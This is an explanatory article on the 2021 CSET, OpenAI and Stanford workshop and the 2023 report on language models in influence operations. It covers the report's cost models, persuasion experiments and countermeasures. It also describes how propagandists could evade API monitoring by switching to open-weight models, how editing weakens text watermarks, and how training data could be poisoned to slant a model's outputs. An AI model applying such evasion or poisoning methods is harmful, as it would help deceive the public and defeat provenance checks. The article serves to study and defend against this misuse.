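# The 2021 CSET, OpenAI and Stanford Internet Observatory workshop on language models and influence operations

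## What was the October 2021 workshop, and why was it held?

In October 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the AI company OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a two-day workshop on covert propaganda written by AI. Thirty specialists in disinformation, machine learning and policy discussed how propagandists might use language models, which generate text, and how to limit the damage. In January 2023 six of the organizers published the workshop's main result, a report titled *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). They concluded that language models would be useful to propagandists and that no single countermeasure would be enough.

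### Influence operations and language models

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The message can be true or false, and the propagandist can be a state, a party, a hired firm or an individual. A government that pays people to pose as ordinary citizens is running an influence operation even if every post is accurate. Some operations try to persuade people, some try to rouse those who already agree, and others only try to distract from an awkward story by filling people's feeds with other content.

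The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that interfered in the 2016 US election. Its staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. In 2016 they used Facebook to organize both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic center in Houston. Hundreds of people worked on the campaign, and those writing in a foreign language left traces, such as a misused idiom or a backtick in place of an apostrophe. It is less clear how much the campaign changed minds. Christopher Bail and colleagues, whose study the 2023 report cites, found no substantial effect on the political attitudes of Twitter users who interacted with the agency's accounts in late 2017. Still, wages and language skills limited what such an operation could do, and a machine that wrote fluent English might remove both limits.

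A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can produce new text on request. It is a neural network, a statistical model with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next word in a passage, adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. The resulting general system can draft a tweet, summarize an article or hold a simple conversation. Developers can then fine-tune it for a particular task by training it further on a small set of examples, which is much cheaper. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that training a leading model from scratch in 2022 cost at least tens of millions of dollars. Any state, and many firms and wealthy individuals, could probably afford to fine-tune an existing one.

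A developer's control over a model also depends on where it runs. With access through an application programming interface (API), a user sends a request to the developer's servers and receives text back. The developer can monitor those requests, limit their number and refuse a customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which the 2023 report calls a "public" model, and run it where the developer can't monitor it. Meta took an intermediate approach, giving some outside researchers copies of a large model under a license that banned certain uses. As of September 2022, the largest public model was two to three times smaller than the largest private ones. Much of the value of API restrictions depended on that gap, because a propagandist who could download an equally good model would have no reason to accept them.

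### Why the question was live in 2021

OpenAI had warned that its own work could be misused in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated fake posts among the likely abuses. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. It then released larger versions in stages, to give people time to study each before the next appeared. GPT-2 would have been an unreliable tool for propaganda. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical subjects.

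OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which it considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and it could not see what people did with downloaded copies.

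OpenAI changed course with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and in June 2020 offered access through an API. OpenAI (2020) explained that it chose an API to bring in revenue, to let smaller companies use a model too large for them to run, and to be able to respond to misuse. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live and said it would cut off customers for uses including astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support.

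It was still unclear whether propagandists would want the technology. On October 14, 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and several other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports the arguments without naming the speakers, because the meeting ran under Chatham House Rules. One participant doubted that the risk was large, arguing that photography and Photoshop had prompted similar fears and had already made the public warier. The participant also argued that human labor might still be more cost-effective, even if a machine could write disinformation. Others thought automation would be far cheaper than training and paying people. Both sides agreed that somebody should study the economics. Some participants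 also thought that leading developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results, which left little time to agree on rules.

The first substantial evidence came in May 2021 from CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to the model.

| Task | What the researchers asked for | Result |
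|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a new perspective | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy narratives in the style of QAnon | Convincing in style; effect on followers unknown |
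| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of a racial, religious or other group | Credible within minutes, with a human partner; often racist or stereotyped |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change views on a policy | Some survey respondents changed their positions |

The last result drew the most attention. After people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. Because a person had thrown out the weak drafts, this is evidence about a person and a machine working together, and CSET presented it that way. GPT-3 could help the people in an operation write far more, but CSET wrote that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA" (the Internet Research Agency), a line that Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted on the day the study was published.

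The CSET researchers presented the work at a public event in September 2021, which Breaking Defense covered in *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*. Micah Musser, one of the researchers, said there was a lot of uncertainty about the survey findings, including how long the effects lasted. When asked whether anyone was already using language models for disinformation outside the laboratory, Musser said "the best we can do at this point is guess". So a few weeks before the workshop, there was good evidence that a language model could write usable propaganda, but almost none about whether propagandists were using one or what it would save them.

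### The hosts, the guests and the format

The panel that September had already brought together three people who would help write the 2023 report. Musser and Katerina Sedova spoke for CSET, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI moderated.

CSET, a policy research center, brought its experiments with GPT-3. OpenAI had built the model and could see some of its misuse because customers used it through the company's API. The Stanford Internet Observatory knew how propagandists worked from investigating networks of fake accounts that social media companies had taken down. It had also traced how Russian military intelligence placed articles by invented journalists in real publications. Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager, had already raised the concern that synthetic text could be "used in bulk, to stitch a blanket of pervasive lies", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the risks of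 language model deepfakes to democracy*.

The organizers circulated a white paper to the participants beforehand. The report names 23 of them:

- From the platforms and the study of influence operations came Yoel Roth, then head of site integrity at Twitter, and Shelby Grossman of the Stanford Internet Observatory.
- The machine learning side included Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, Yacine Jernite of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models.
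- Herb Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, attended, as did Elizabeth Seger and Aviv Ovadya, who study how societies keep their information reliable.
- OpenAI's Miles Brundage had also co-written the summary of the October 2020 meeting.

The workshop's guests had opposing interests in whether access to language models should be restricted. OpenAI was selling controlled access to its model, while other guests were building models to release openly. EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model for anyone to download in February 2022, and the BigScience project, which Hugging Face led, released one as large as GPT-3 that July.

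The hosts do not appear to have published an agenda or minutes, so outsiders know the discussion only through the report. The closest thing to a participant's account is a commentary by a group from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, three of whom had attended the workshop. They praised the report for neither catastrophizing nor being too optimistic about remedies, but thought it paid too little attention to ways AI might help people judge information. They were commenting on the published text, however, not on what was said at the workshop.

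### From the workshop to the report

The workshop's report appeared fifteen months later. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) mentioned that the company had "recently co-organized a workshop on the subject" and promised details in a later publication. The post also described what OpenAI had learned from policing its API. The company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. Spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies had been more common than it expected. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had relied on long misleading articles, but in a later pilot study such caps had little effect on violations. The company came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the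 bigger danger. These observations covered only people OpenAI caught misusing its own service, so the company could not tell from them how common AI propaganda was elsewhere.

The six authors were Josh Goldstein, Sastry, Musser, DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Sedova. Goldstein began the project as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and finished it at CSET; Gentzel worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. They drew on the white paper, the workshop and months of further research, and many participants commented on a draft. They wrote in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* that their purpose was to outline countermeasures before propagandists used language models at scale. The report sorts the expected changes by who runs a campaign, how they run it and what it contains, and possible countermeasures by four stages, from building a model to the effect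 on a reader. They wrote most of the report before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its survey of available models stops at September of that year.

Goldstein and colleagues say that their report is "inherently speculative", that it does not represent a consensus of the participants, and that they do not endorse any particular countermeasure. They cover text but not images, audio or video, because disinformation researchers had studied text less, readers found it especially hard to tell machine-written text from human writing, and access to text models was spreading fast. They also leave out censorship and other forms of information control, and do not assess the intentions of any particular government.

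The report also discloses a conflict of interest. Several authors worked for AI developers, and they did not represent many of the communities that AI propaganda might harm. The conflict matters because one countermeasure in the report, keeping strong models behind an API with strict rules, was also how OpenAI earned money from GPT-3. The report does present the case against this proposal, including the risk of concentrating power in a few companies. The proposal still warrants closer scrutiny than, say, a media literacy campaign, from which no host stood to profit.

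### The Observatory and the authors since

The Stanford Internet Observatory has since lost much of the team that worked on influence operations. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the Observatory, after lawsuits and congressional investigations by Republicans who accused its researchers of helping the government censor speech. Alex Stamos, the founding director, had already stepped down, and the university had not renewed DiResta's contract. Stanford disputed this account, saying that it had not shut the Observatory down because of outside pressure, that the founding grants were running out, and that the Observatory's work, including research on child safety, would continue under new leadership.

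DiResta later moved to Georgetown. Goldstein is a research fellow in CSET's CyberAI Project, according to CSET's profile *Josh A. Goldstein*. He and DiResta still write together, most recently on how states combine open and covert propaganda. When the report came out, Sastry was at OpenAI and Musser was at CSET. Gentzel had moved to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and Sedova had joined the US government.

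## How did the report expect language models to change influence operations?

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to bring in more propagandists, make campaigns cheaper and larger, and make propaganda more convincing and harder to trace. They had high confidence only that language models would be useful for influence operations. They presented the rest as possibilities and said that their projections were not explicit forecasts.

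The researchers were confident in their predictions because they expected existing trends to continue. Models were becoming easier to instruct, less prone to obvious errors and cheaper. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train in 2020, but by 2022 the company MosaicML could train a model of similar quality for less than $500,000.

### The ABC framework and the seven predictions

The report sorts its predictions using the ABC framework, which Camille François (2019) proposed in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* as a guide for regulators and technology companies. The actors are the people behind a campaign, who usually hide their identity. Behavior covers their techniques, such as using automated accounts or paid clicks to make a few people look like many. Content is what the messages say. François thought that each group fighting disinformation was looking at only one part of it. The American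 public worried about who was a Russian troll, companies policed behavior, and governments concentrated on content. A campaign can also be deceptive in some parts but not others, as when real activists use automated accounts.

| Part of the campaign | Expected change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Cheap text puts campaigns within reach of more people |
| Actors | A larger role for hired firms | Firms that automate their writing gain an edge over rivals |
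| Behavior | Larger campaigns | Output depends less on the number of writers |
| Behavior | Cheaper versions of existing tactics | Work such as testing messages on several platforms takes less labor |
| Behavior | New tactics | A model can write a reply on the spot, as in a one-on-one chat |
| Content | More credible and persuasive messages | A model can make up for a writer's poor grasp of the audience's language and culture |
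| Content | Propaganda that is harder to discover | Every post can have different wording |

Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* argued that the ABC framework left out distribution, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) outlined a version that added degree and effect. Distribution matters particularly for language models, because a model can write a post but can't supply an audience for it.

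### Actors

As evidence that people with few resources could become propagandists, Goldstein and colleagues cited two who had already run something like a campaign alone.

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning specialist with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on posts from a notoriously toxic board of the forum 4chan. Mellor's *This breaches every principle of human research ethics* (2022) gives the number of posts as 134.5 million. Bots running the model, which Kilcher named GPT-4chan, then posted more than 30,000 times on the same board within a few days. The board's users are anonymous, which should have made the bots hard to spot, but people identified them after a few days, according to Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022). Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back. The episode is good evidence that one person could produce a lot of text. Kilcher was provoking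 the board for a video, not trying to change anyone's mind, so it is poor evidence about persuasion.

The other demonstration was more careful. In October 2019 the US government was collecting public comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid program, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss describes fine-tuning the smallest version of GPT-2 and using a bot to submit 1,001 comments over four days. These made up 55.3 percent of all comments received. Weiss then asked 108 people, after some training, to tell the machine's comments from the others. They classified the machine's comments correctly 49.63 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Weiss withdrew the comments afterward. The 2023 report calls Weiss a medical student, but the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad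 flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) describes a 21-year-old undergraduate, which if anything strengthens the point that this didn't take an expert. The bot succeeded partly because the website had weak defenses, and Weiss recommended adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

The prediction about hired firms was based on a trend that predated language models, in which governments and political parties increasingly paid outside companies, including ordinary marketing and public relations firms, to run their campaigns. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites research that found public contracts worth at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020. A firm has more reason to cut costs than a government office does. It also has legitimate uses for a language model, so an AI company that screens its customers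 would probably approve it.

### Behavior

The simplest change the report expected was that a model would replace or assist the people who write posts and articles. Existing tactics would become cheaper too. Propagandists often test a message on one platform before spreading it on others, and with a model they could test many more versions.

Language models could also flood the channels through which officials hear from the public. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested this by sending more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 the other half, on six issues including guns, taxes and policing, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. The researchers assumed that a busy legislator would not answer a clearly robotic message. They reported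 in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that response rates for both kinds of email were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. On some other issues, legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often. A reply suggests that the email passed as a constituent's, but not that it changed the legislator's position.

The report's predictions about new tactics were more speculative. A website can already send different readers to different articles, but a person has to write each one. A language model could write a separate article for every combination of age, location and political leaning. Goldstein and colleagues did not know whether this would be worth the effort, because it depends on how much more persuasive a tailored article is than a good general one.

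The report also considered chatbots a likely tool for propagandists. A chatbot could pose as a social media user or a customer support agent and argue with one person at a time, for as long as that person kept answering. The evidence for this was indirect. A 2021 experiment had found that talking to a chatbot could make people more willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19, but that chatbot gave accurate information, and a covert political one might not work as well. Propagandists might also corrupt somebody else's chatbot, as users did in 2016 with Microsoft's Tay, which soon began producing racist posts.

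### Content

The report argued that language models could make influence operations harder to discover because they can write varied text without a template. Investigators had often caught propagandists through their shortcuts, such as using networks of automated accounts to post the same text, known as copypasta. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. According to Weiss, more than 21 million were made by swapping words in a template, and researchers could identify them afterward.

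Propagandists had similar trouble with long articles. Journalists invented by Russian military intelligence came under suspicion when an editor noticed that they were plagiarizing one another. People linked to the Internet Research Agency then hired real freelancers to write for their sites, some of whom grew suspicious and looked into who was paying them. A model that writes an original article in seconds removes the need to plagiarize or hire freelancers. The report expected detection systems to rely more on other clues, such as how the accounts behave.

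The evidence that machine-written text was good enough for influence operations varied in quality. In one test, people could distinguish GPT-3's news articles from real ones only slightly more often than by chance. For short posts, the report prints the most retweeted message from a Russian-backed campaign run from Ghana beside a language model's tweet on the same subject, and concludes that models could already match real operations. This conclusion rests on one pair of tweets, with no test of how readers reacted.

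### When is a machine cheaper than a writer?

The predictions about scale and new propagandists both depend on language models saving money. Goldstein and colleagues supported this assumption with a short calculation. If a propagandist pays writers w dollars an hour and each writes L posts an hour, a human-written post costs w/L dollars.

If a model drafts the posts, somebody still has to read them. Let reviewing be a times faster than writing, and let c be the cost of running the model for one draft. Each draft then costs w/(aL) + c. Only a share p of the drafts, the usable rate, is good enough to post, so the reviewer needs 1/p drafts on average to find one. A usable machine post therefore costs:

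(w/(aL) + c) / p

When c is small, the machine is cheaper if a > 1/p, which means that reading drafts until one is usable takes less time than writing a post from scratch.

For example, if a writer earns $4 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, each post costs $0.40. If the writer can review drafts five times faster than writing posts, and running the model costs $0.01 per draft, each draft costs $0.09 to generate and review. A usable machine-written post then costs $0.36 if 25% of the drafts are usable and about $0.11 if 80% are. If only 20% are usable, it costs $0.45, more than a human-written post, because reviewing five drafts takes as long as writing one post and the propagandist also pays for the model. The two methods cost the same when 22.5% of the drafts are usable.

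### Musser's cost analysis

In August 2023 Musser published a fuller version that used real wages. These are hard to find, because propagandists don't publish their accounts. Musser relied mainly on three pieces of reporting about Russia:

- *BuzzFeed News* had found Internet Research Agency job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 that offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour.
- An earlier *BuzzFeed News* article on the agency's budget implied wages of $3.62 to $5.44, and quotas of about five or six tweets an hour.
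- A reporter for the St. Petersburg publication *Fontanka* interviewed for a job at a group called Cyber Front Z in 2022. It offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift.

By these figures, a human-written post costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44. Musser found no data on how much faster propagandists review posts than write them, so Musser used a range of 2 to 10 times from studies of programmers using AI assistants. Because the inputs were so uncertain, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and calculated the result for each.

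On average, a model became worth using once about 25 percent of its output was usable, with most results between 12 and 51 percent. A highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70 percent. With a usable rate of 75 percent, a propagandist would save about $3 million over ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each exceeded ten million posts. Some of those posts were already automated, including many that quoted the Quran, so a language model would not have saved much on them.

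Musser also asked whether an AI company could deter propagandists by monitoring its API and banning them. A banned user can open a new account, so each ban wastes perhaps an hour of a worker's time. If hiring writers were the only alternative, the company would have to catch about 4 percent of outputs to make a good model not worth using. That would be difficult, but catching far fewer would still raise the propagandist's costs.

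Open-weight models weaken this deterrent. In the example above, a monitored model with a usable rate of 0.8 produces posts for about $0.11 each, compared with $0.40 for a human writer, so monitoring could add up to $0.29 per post before the propagandist gave up on the model. But if an open-weight model with a usable rate of 0.72 can produce posts for $0.125 each, the propagandist will switch to it once monitoring adds little more than a cent. For a similar case, Musser estimated that monitoring would cost the propagandist less than $250,000 over ten million posts. In a plain-language summary, CSET's *How much money could large language models save propagandists*, Musser suggested that catching about 1 percent of outputs might be enough to make propagandists switch. Monitoring would therefore mainly push propagandists to a different model rather than stop them from using one.

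Building a model specially for propaganda made little economic sense, even for a state. Musser compared spending $600 to fine-tune an open-weight model so that 85 percent of its output was usable with spending $4.6 million to train a model whose output was always usable. The expensive model paid off only after about 410 million posts. By one well-known estimate, the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year, which would be enough. But many separate officials write those comments, so no single office would recover the cost, and a better free model might appear in the meantime.

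The analysis covers only the cost of writing. Running a large network of fake accounts and keeping platforms from removing them may cost more than writing their posts. If so, even a 70 percent saving on writing would be a small part of the budget. The analysis also ignores any improvement in quality, which might matter more to a propagandist than the money, and it assumes that propagandists look for the cheapest option. Musser doubted this assumption, noting that Russia had been slow to adopt fake video and that some Twitter accounts in 2023 had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by mistake. Their operators seem to have used the most convenient model and not checked its output.

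### Was GPT-3's propaganda persuasive?

Cheap text is of little use to a propagandist if it doesn't persuade people. The 2023 report cited a then-unpublished experiment by Goldstein and four Stanford researchers, later published in *PNAS Nexus* as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The experiment compared the persuasiveness of GPT-3's text with that of real propaganda, which CSET's earlier survey had not done.

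The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico, and another that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with its main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. GPT-3 wrote three versions of each article, 18 in all.

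In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person read articles on two of the six subjects and said how much they agreed with the main point. They also rated the main points of the other four subjects without reading about them, and those ratings served as the control.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
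| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| Better instructions, and only the best article on each subject | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3 did slightly worse than the real propagandists. When people either removed weak articles or gave it better instructions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Sixteen of the 18 articles (89 percent) made the intended point. That is far above Musser's break-even rate of 25 percent, although the cost figures are for short posts and the experiment used articles.

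The result in the last row needs more caution. The researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles, so a propagandist would have to test drafts on readers to do as well. The survey also gave people an article to read and then measured their agreement with claims that many of them had probably never considered. On social media, most people would scroll past the article. The comparison between GPT-3 and real propaganda is therefore more reliable than the size of either effect.

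### Does propaganda work at all?

Goldstein and colleagues wrote that the impact of influence operations is usually hard to measure. Researchers often count clicks and shares, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and they rarely have a comparable group of people who didn't see the campaign. Propagandists have the same problem, and intelligence agencies have historically exaggerated their successes to win favor at home. The report cites strong evidence that long mass media campaigns affect beliefs and behavior, but much less for social media, where a study of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts found no substantial effect.

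The authors were concerned because a lack of resources, poor writing and early discovery held campaigns back, and language models might help with all three. They also thought a campaign could do harm without persuading anyone. If people know that fake accounts are common, they may stop trusting real ones, and even a campaign that platforms catch can add to that suspicion.

### The critical unknowns

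The report lists five questions whose answers would decide how far propagandists adopted language models.

It was unclear which abilities would emerge from general research. Few people in 2017 expected that the language models of 2022 would do arithmetic without specific training. Work on reasoning might likewise produce a model that is very good at persuasion, even if its developers did not intend it. In that case, almost any large AI project would carry some risk.

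It was unclear whether specialized models would work better than general ones. A propagandist could train a model on data about which messages people click on, copying methods that advertisers have a commercial reason to develop. Someone could also alter a model's training data so that an ordinary product, such as a news summarizer, gave slanted results without its users knowing.

The more organizations built powerful models, the better a propagandist's chances of buying or stealing one. A determined state might also build its own. But if most campaigns needed only large numbers of short posts, which existing models could already write, there would be little reason to pay for a more powerful model.

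Goldstein and colleagues considered whether norms might form against using language models for propaganda. They pointed out that states have held back from using nuclear weapons and mercenaries even when they might have gained from it. They imagined a group of countries promising not to use the models this way, or marketing firms adopting a similar rule. The closest existing example they cited was an open letter in which AI researchers condemned GPT-4chan. The nuclear comparison was the weakest of their analogies, since a covert campaign is much easier to deny than a nuclear strike.

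Fake profile photographs became common in influence operations after websites began offering computer-generated faces at the click of a button. The report suggested that easy public tools might do the same for generated text, and noted that in 2022 there was no free online tool for producing large amounts of state-of-the-art text. ChatGPT was available by the time the report came out.

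## Which countermeasures did the report weigh, and what has become of them?

Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 14 measures meant to make language models less useful to propagandists, and endorsed none of them. Some have made progress since, especially marking AI-generated text, which EU law began to require in August 2026. But cooperation between the US government and social media companies has weakened.

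### The kill chain and the four tests

The survey follows a kill chain, a list of the steps an attacker must complete, each of which gives a defender a chance to intervene. A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs four things:

1. a model that can write realistic text
2. reliable access to it, whether by using someone else's model, building one or stealing one
3. a way to distribute the text, such as social media accounts or a fake news site
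4. an audience that the text can sway

Goldstein and colleagues judged each mitigation by four tests. Technical feasibility is whether anyone knows how to build it. Social feasibility depends on whether one organization can act alone, whether it has a reason to, and whether current law allows it. Downside risk covers harms the measure might cause, such as censorship or lost privacy, and impact is how far it would reduce the threat. A measure can do well on one test and fail another. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would end the threat but nobody could do it, while warning people about such text is easy but would achieve much less.

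| Stage | Mitigation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Developers make output more detectable | Technically hard, and all developers would have to take part |
| Model design | Developers make models more factual | Propaganda can be true |
| Model design | Developers or others spread radioactive data online | May not work for text |
| Model design | Governments restrict the collection of training data | Needs strong political will and binds only some countries |
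| Model design | Governments control AI hardware | Could raise international tensions and hurt legitimate businesses |
| Access | AI companies restrict use more strictly | Each company has a reason not to |
| Access | AI companies agree on norms for releasing models | Cannot recall models that are already public |
| Access | AI companies fix security weaknesses | Blocks only theft and tampering |
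| Distribution | Platforms and AI companies identify AI text together | Misses encrypted channels and unwilling platforms |
| Distribution | Platforms require proof of personhood | Determined propagandists can pass the checks |
| Distribution | Bodies that take public comments protect themselves | May discourage real people from commenting |
| Distribution | Industry adopts provenance standards | Needs coordination across the internet |
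| Audience | Institutions teach media literacy | May reduce trust in true content |
| Audience | Developers offer AI tools for checking information | Tools may be biased, and people may rely on them too much |

Goldstein and colleagues did not settle whether companies should adopt these measures voluntarily or governments should compel them. They also left out ways to discourage propagandists directly, such as threatening to retaliate.

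### Marking the text

In 2023 nobody knew whether developers could build a language model whose output a detector would reliably recognize. The report considered using radioactive data, which is training data altered imperceptibly so that people can later recognize the output of any model trained on it. Researchers at Meta had shown that this worked for images even when only 1 percent of the training data was radioactive. Few researchers had tried the method on language models, and a pattern is much harder to hide in a short text than in an image.

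A developer could add radioactive data to its own training set, or a government or media company could scatter it across the internet for future developers to collect. The second approach needs far less cooperation but would mean secretly posting large amounts of altered text. Goldstein and colleagues doubted that any one group should have the authority to change the internet so drastically. This approach would also not affect existing models, and developers might filter the data out.

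The large AI companies have adopted a different technique, which marks the text as the model writes it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. A secret key determines which tokens are favored, and the model picks those more often where several words would fit. Anyone with the key can then count how often favored tokens appear in the text.

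Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could be swapped for similar ones. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight match the key, compared with four in ordinary text. If an ordinary word has an even chance of matching, at least seven of eight would match by luck about 3.5 percent of the time, so a paragraph that short proves little. At least 70 of 80 would match by luck less than once in 100 billion tries. A watermark also needs places where the model has a choice. A sentence that asks for the title of Newton's most famous book has only one sensible ending, so Claude's mark may fail on factual passages as well as short ones. Kanchwala also reports this limit in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*.

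Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide from every Claude model launched since August 2, 2026, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*. Critics had long faulted OpenAI for not watermarking ChatGPT's text. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* attributes the company's caution to concerns that people might get around a watermark and that it might affect non-English writers. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only in the EU. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that API customers anywhere can choose to turn the watermark on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early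 technology with "significant limitations".

These companies moved at about the same time because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026 and to older ones since December 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The requirement partly solves the coordination problem that Goldstein and colleagues expected to defeat detectable models, because a developer that marks its text no longer loses customers to rivals that don't, at least in Europe.

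### What a watermark can't catch

OpenAI's detector catches about 80 percent of watermarked passages 200 tokens long when set to flag no more than 1 percent of unmarked text by mistake (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Even a 1 percent error rate is high for a social media company, which would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million human-written posts of that length it scanned. Editing also weakens the watermark (Southern 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

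Length is a bigger problem for catching influence operations. The EU's code of practice doesn't ask companies to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and most social media posts are shorter than that. According to Uuk (2026) in *The Watermarking Era*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with the main AI companies. OpenAI had come to consider such short posts the bigger danger by 2022, and Goldstein and colleagues thought that linking a single post to a model would probably remain impossible.

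Few people can check text for a watermark because AI companies keep tight control of their detectors and keys, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. Each company also has its own system. One criterion in a study for the European Commission (2026) was whether a single detector could work for every company's text. Until one does, a platform would have to run a separate check for each model, and it would still miss text from open-weight models whose users don't apply a watermark.

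Making models more factual could help a propagandist. Successful campaigns usually build on something true, and a model that avoids obvious falsehoods may be more persuasive than one that often produces them.

### Controls on chips

Goldstein and colleagues also considered stopping some models from being built, by limiting who can buy or use the specialized chips that train them. Governments could make companies disclose large training projects, cap the computing power each may use, or restrict exports. Use of the chips was hard to monitor. By one estimate, training a model 200 times larger than the largest of the time would have needed less than 0.5 percent of the world's cloud computing, and a cloud company couldn't easily tell whether a customer was training a language model or simulating the climate.

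Export controls were easier because few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of both, and of chip design software, to China, and it has since tightened the rules. Goldstein and colleagues warned that such controls would also have to cover stockpiled chips and chips resold through other countries.

The US government adopted these controls for national security, especially to slow China's military and its AI industry, not to stop propaganda. They are poorly suited to stopping propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues noted that the most influential propagandists are often governments, which are also the best able to get around hardware restrictions. And a campaign doesn't need the newest chips if it can run a model someone else has trained.

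### Access and release

An AI company that offers API access can tighten its rules, for example by serving only trusted institutions. Goldstein and colleagues called such restrictions a collective action problem, because they work only if most companies adopt them, but each company can win customers by being less strict. OpenAI had already relaxed its own rules, replacing its early vetting of API customers with a faster, more automated sign-up by November 2021. In June 2022, OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21, published shared guidelines for releasing language models. Goldstein and colleagues thought it was too early to tell how much difference the guidelines would make.

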